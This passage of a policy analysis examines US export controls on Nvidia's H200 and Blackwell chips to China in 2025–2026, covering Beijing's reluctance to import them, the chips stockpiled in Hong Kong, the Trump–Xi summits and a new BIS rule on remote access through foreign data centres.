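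The official explanation did not mention Huawei. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000. It capped each product's shipments to China at half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. Estimates of Huawei's strength may still have influenced the decision, since a government could leave its opinion of a rival out of public statements for diplomatic reasons.

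The policy also did not follow from the assessment. If Huawei had a system as good as one built from Blackwells, holding back Blackwells would not give American customers an 18-month lead, and Nvidia would have little chance of beating that system with an older chip. An official who fully believed the comparison should have argued for selling Blackwells. Trump's compromise makes more sense as a middle position between Nvidia and its critics.

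The administration also kept to the policy after the forecast began to look wrong. In July 2026, when Huawei was clearly not on course for millions of 910Cs, Commerce was still approving new Chinese buyers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The wish for calm relations with China explains this better than the forecast does. The same report says Commerce had added no Chinese companies to one of its export control lists since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade, and was holding back more than 100 proposed additions to the Entity List.

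### Beijing holds back the H200

Alibaba and ByteDance asked Nvidia about large orders of the H200 within two days of Trump's announcement, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). Its sources said that no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training AI models. The Chinese government was less enthusiastic. Patel and colleagues had predicted this that September, writing that Beijing wanted control of its AI hardware and would never want to depend on foreign powers.

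Each side in Washington interpreted Beijing's reluctance to fit its own argument. Administration officials told Semafor that it showed China feared American chips would weaken the incentive to build its own. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that by January, Sacks was saying China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation became less convincing when Beijing still held back after Washington offered a much better chip, though China could have been waiting for Blackwells.

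Nvidia's H200 chips were slow to reach China. In January 2026 China reportedly approved the purchase of 400,000 H200s, but in April Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*. He blamed Beijing for steering investment to its own industry. By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which also worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" had been shipped.

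In early November, sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). The stockpile's nominal processing power was almost equal to that of all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 combined. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

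Sacks was therefore right that the Chinese government was not desperate for Nvidia's chips, but Chinese companies were eager for them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the rules allowed. Companies with enough Ascend chips would have had little reason to pay that price or order those cards. Beijing was accepting a shortage to protect its own chipmakers.

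On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia gave no reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stock of 600,000 chips reported by Reuters' sources, because it would mean a price of only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the sources overestimated the number.

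### Quiet summits and a new rule

Export controls received little attention when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, even though Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sat at the presidents' table at the state dinner. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the American side had taken controls with a national security purpose "off the table", and China left controls out of its list of eight results from the summit, The Korea Times reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange, since Xi had regularly complained to Biden about the controls. He attributed the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips.

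Chan's explanation is plausible and fits the market figures. TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, but part of that fall came from Beijing's own restrictions. Greer's remark also suggests a simpler reason, that China saw no point in asking for something the Americans had refused to discuss. And a week before the summit, one of Huawei's chairmen had said the company could not make enough chips for China.

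The next change in American policy had little to do with Huawei. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule on foreign data centres. Chinese companies can use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time on computers in other countries. The rule requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

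News reports connect the rule to a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, amid a controversy involving an alleged Chinese spy. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the administration had been trying since then to close loopholes in the chip controls. The resignation probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and Kessler had told Congress in July to expect further action on chips. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that officials outside Commerce had taken over the policy. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the State Department,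 led by Marco Rubio, also helped draft the latest restrictions. As a senator in 2023, Rubio had cited the Mate 60 Pro as proof that the controls were too weak.

Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, and neither did China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, although the new rule took effect that day and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced chips. That would repeat his approach to the H200, and it depends on how fast Nvidia's chips improve, regardless of Huawei's progress.

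Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate Huang. But on 4 December Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that he was "back in the chair", and predicted that policy would not return to what it had been. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two days earlier, Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle somewhere between bargaining over export controls and enforcing them strictly. If the new rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of their access to Nvidia's chips abroad and will need more chips at home. Huawei would then gain customers, which the H200 approval was supposed to prevent.
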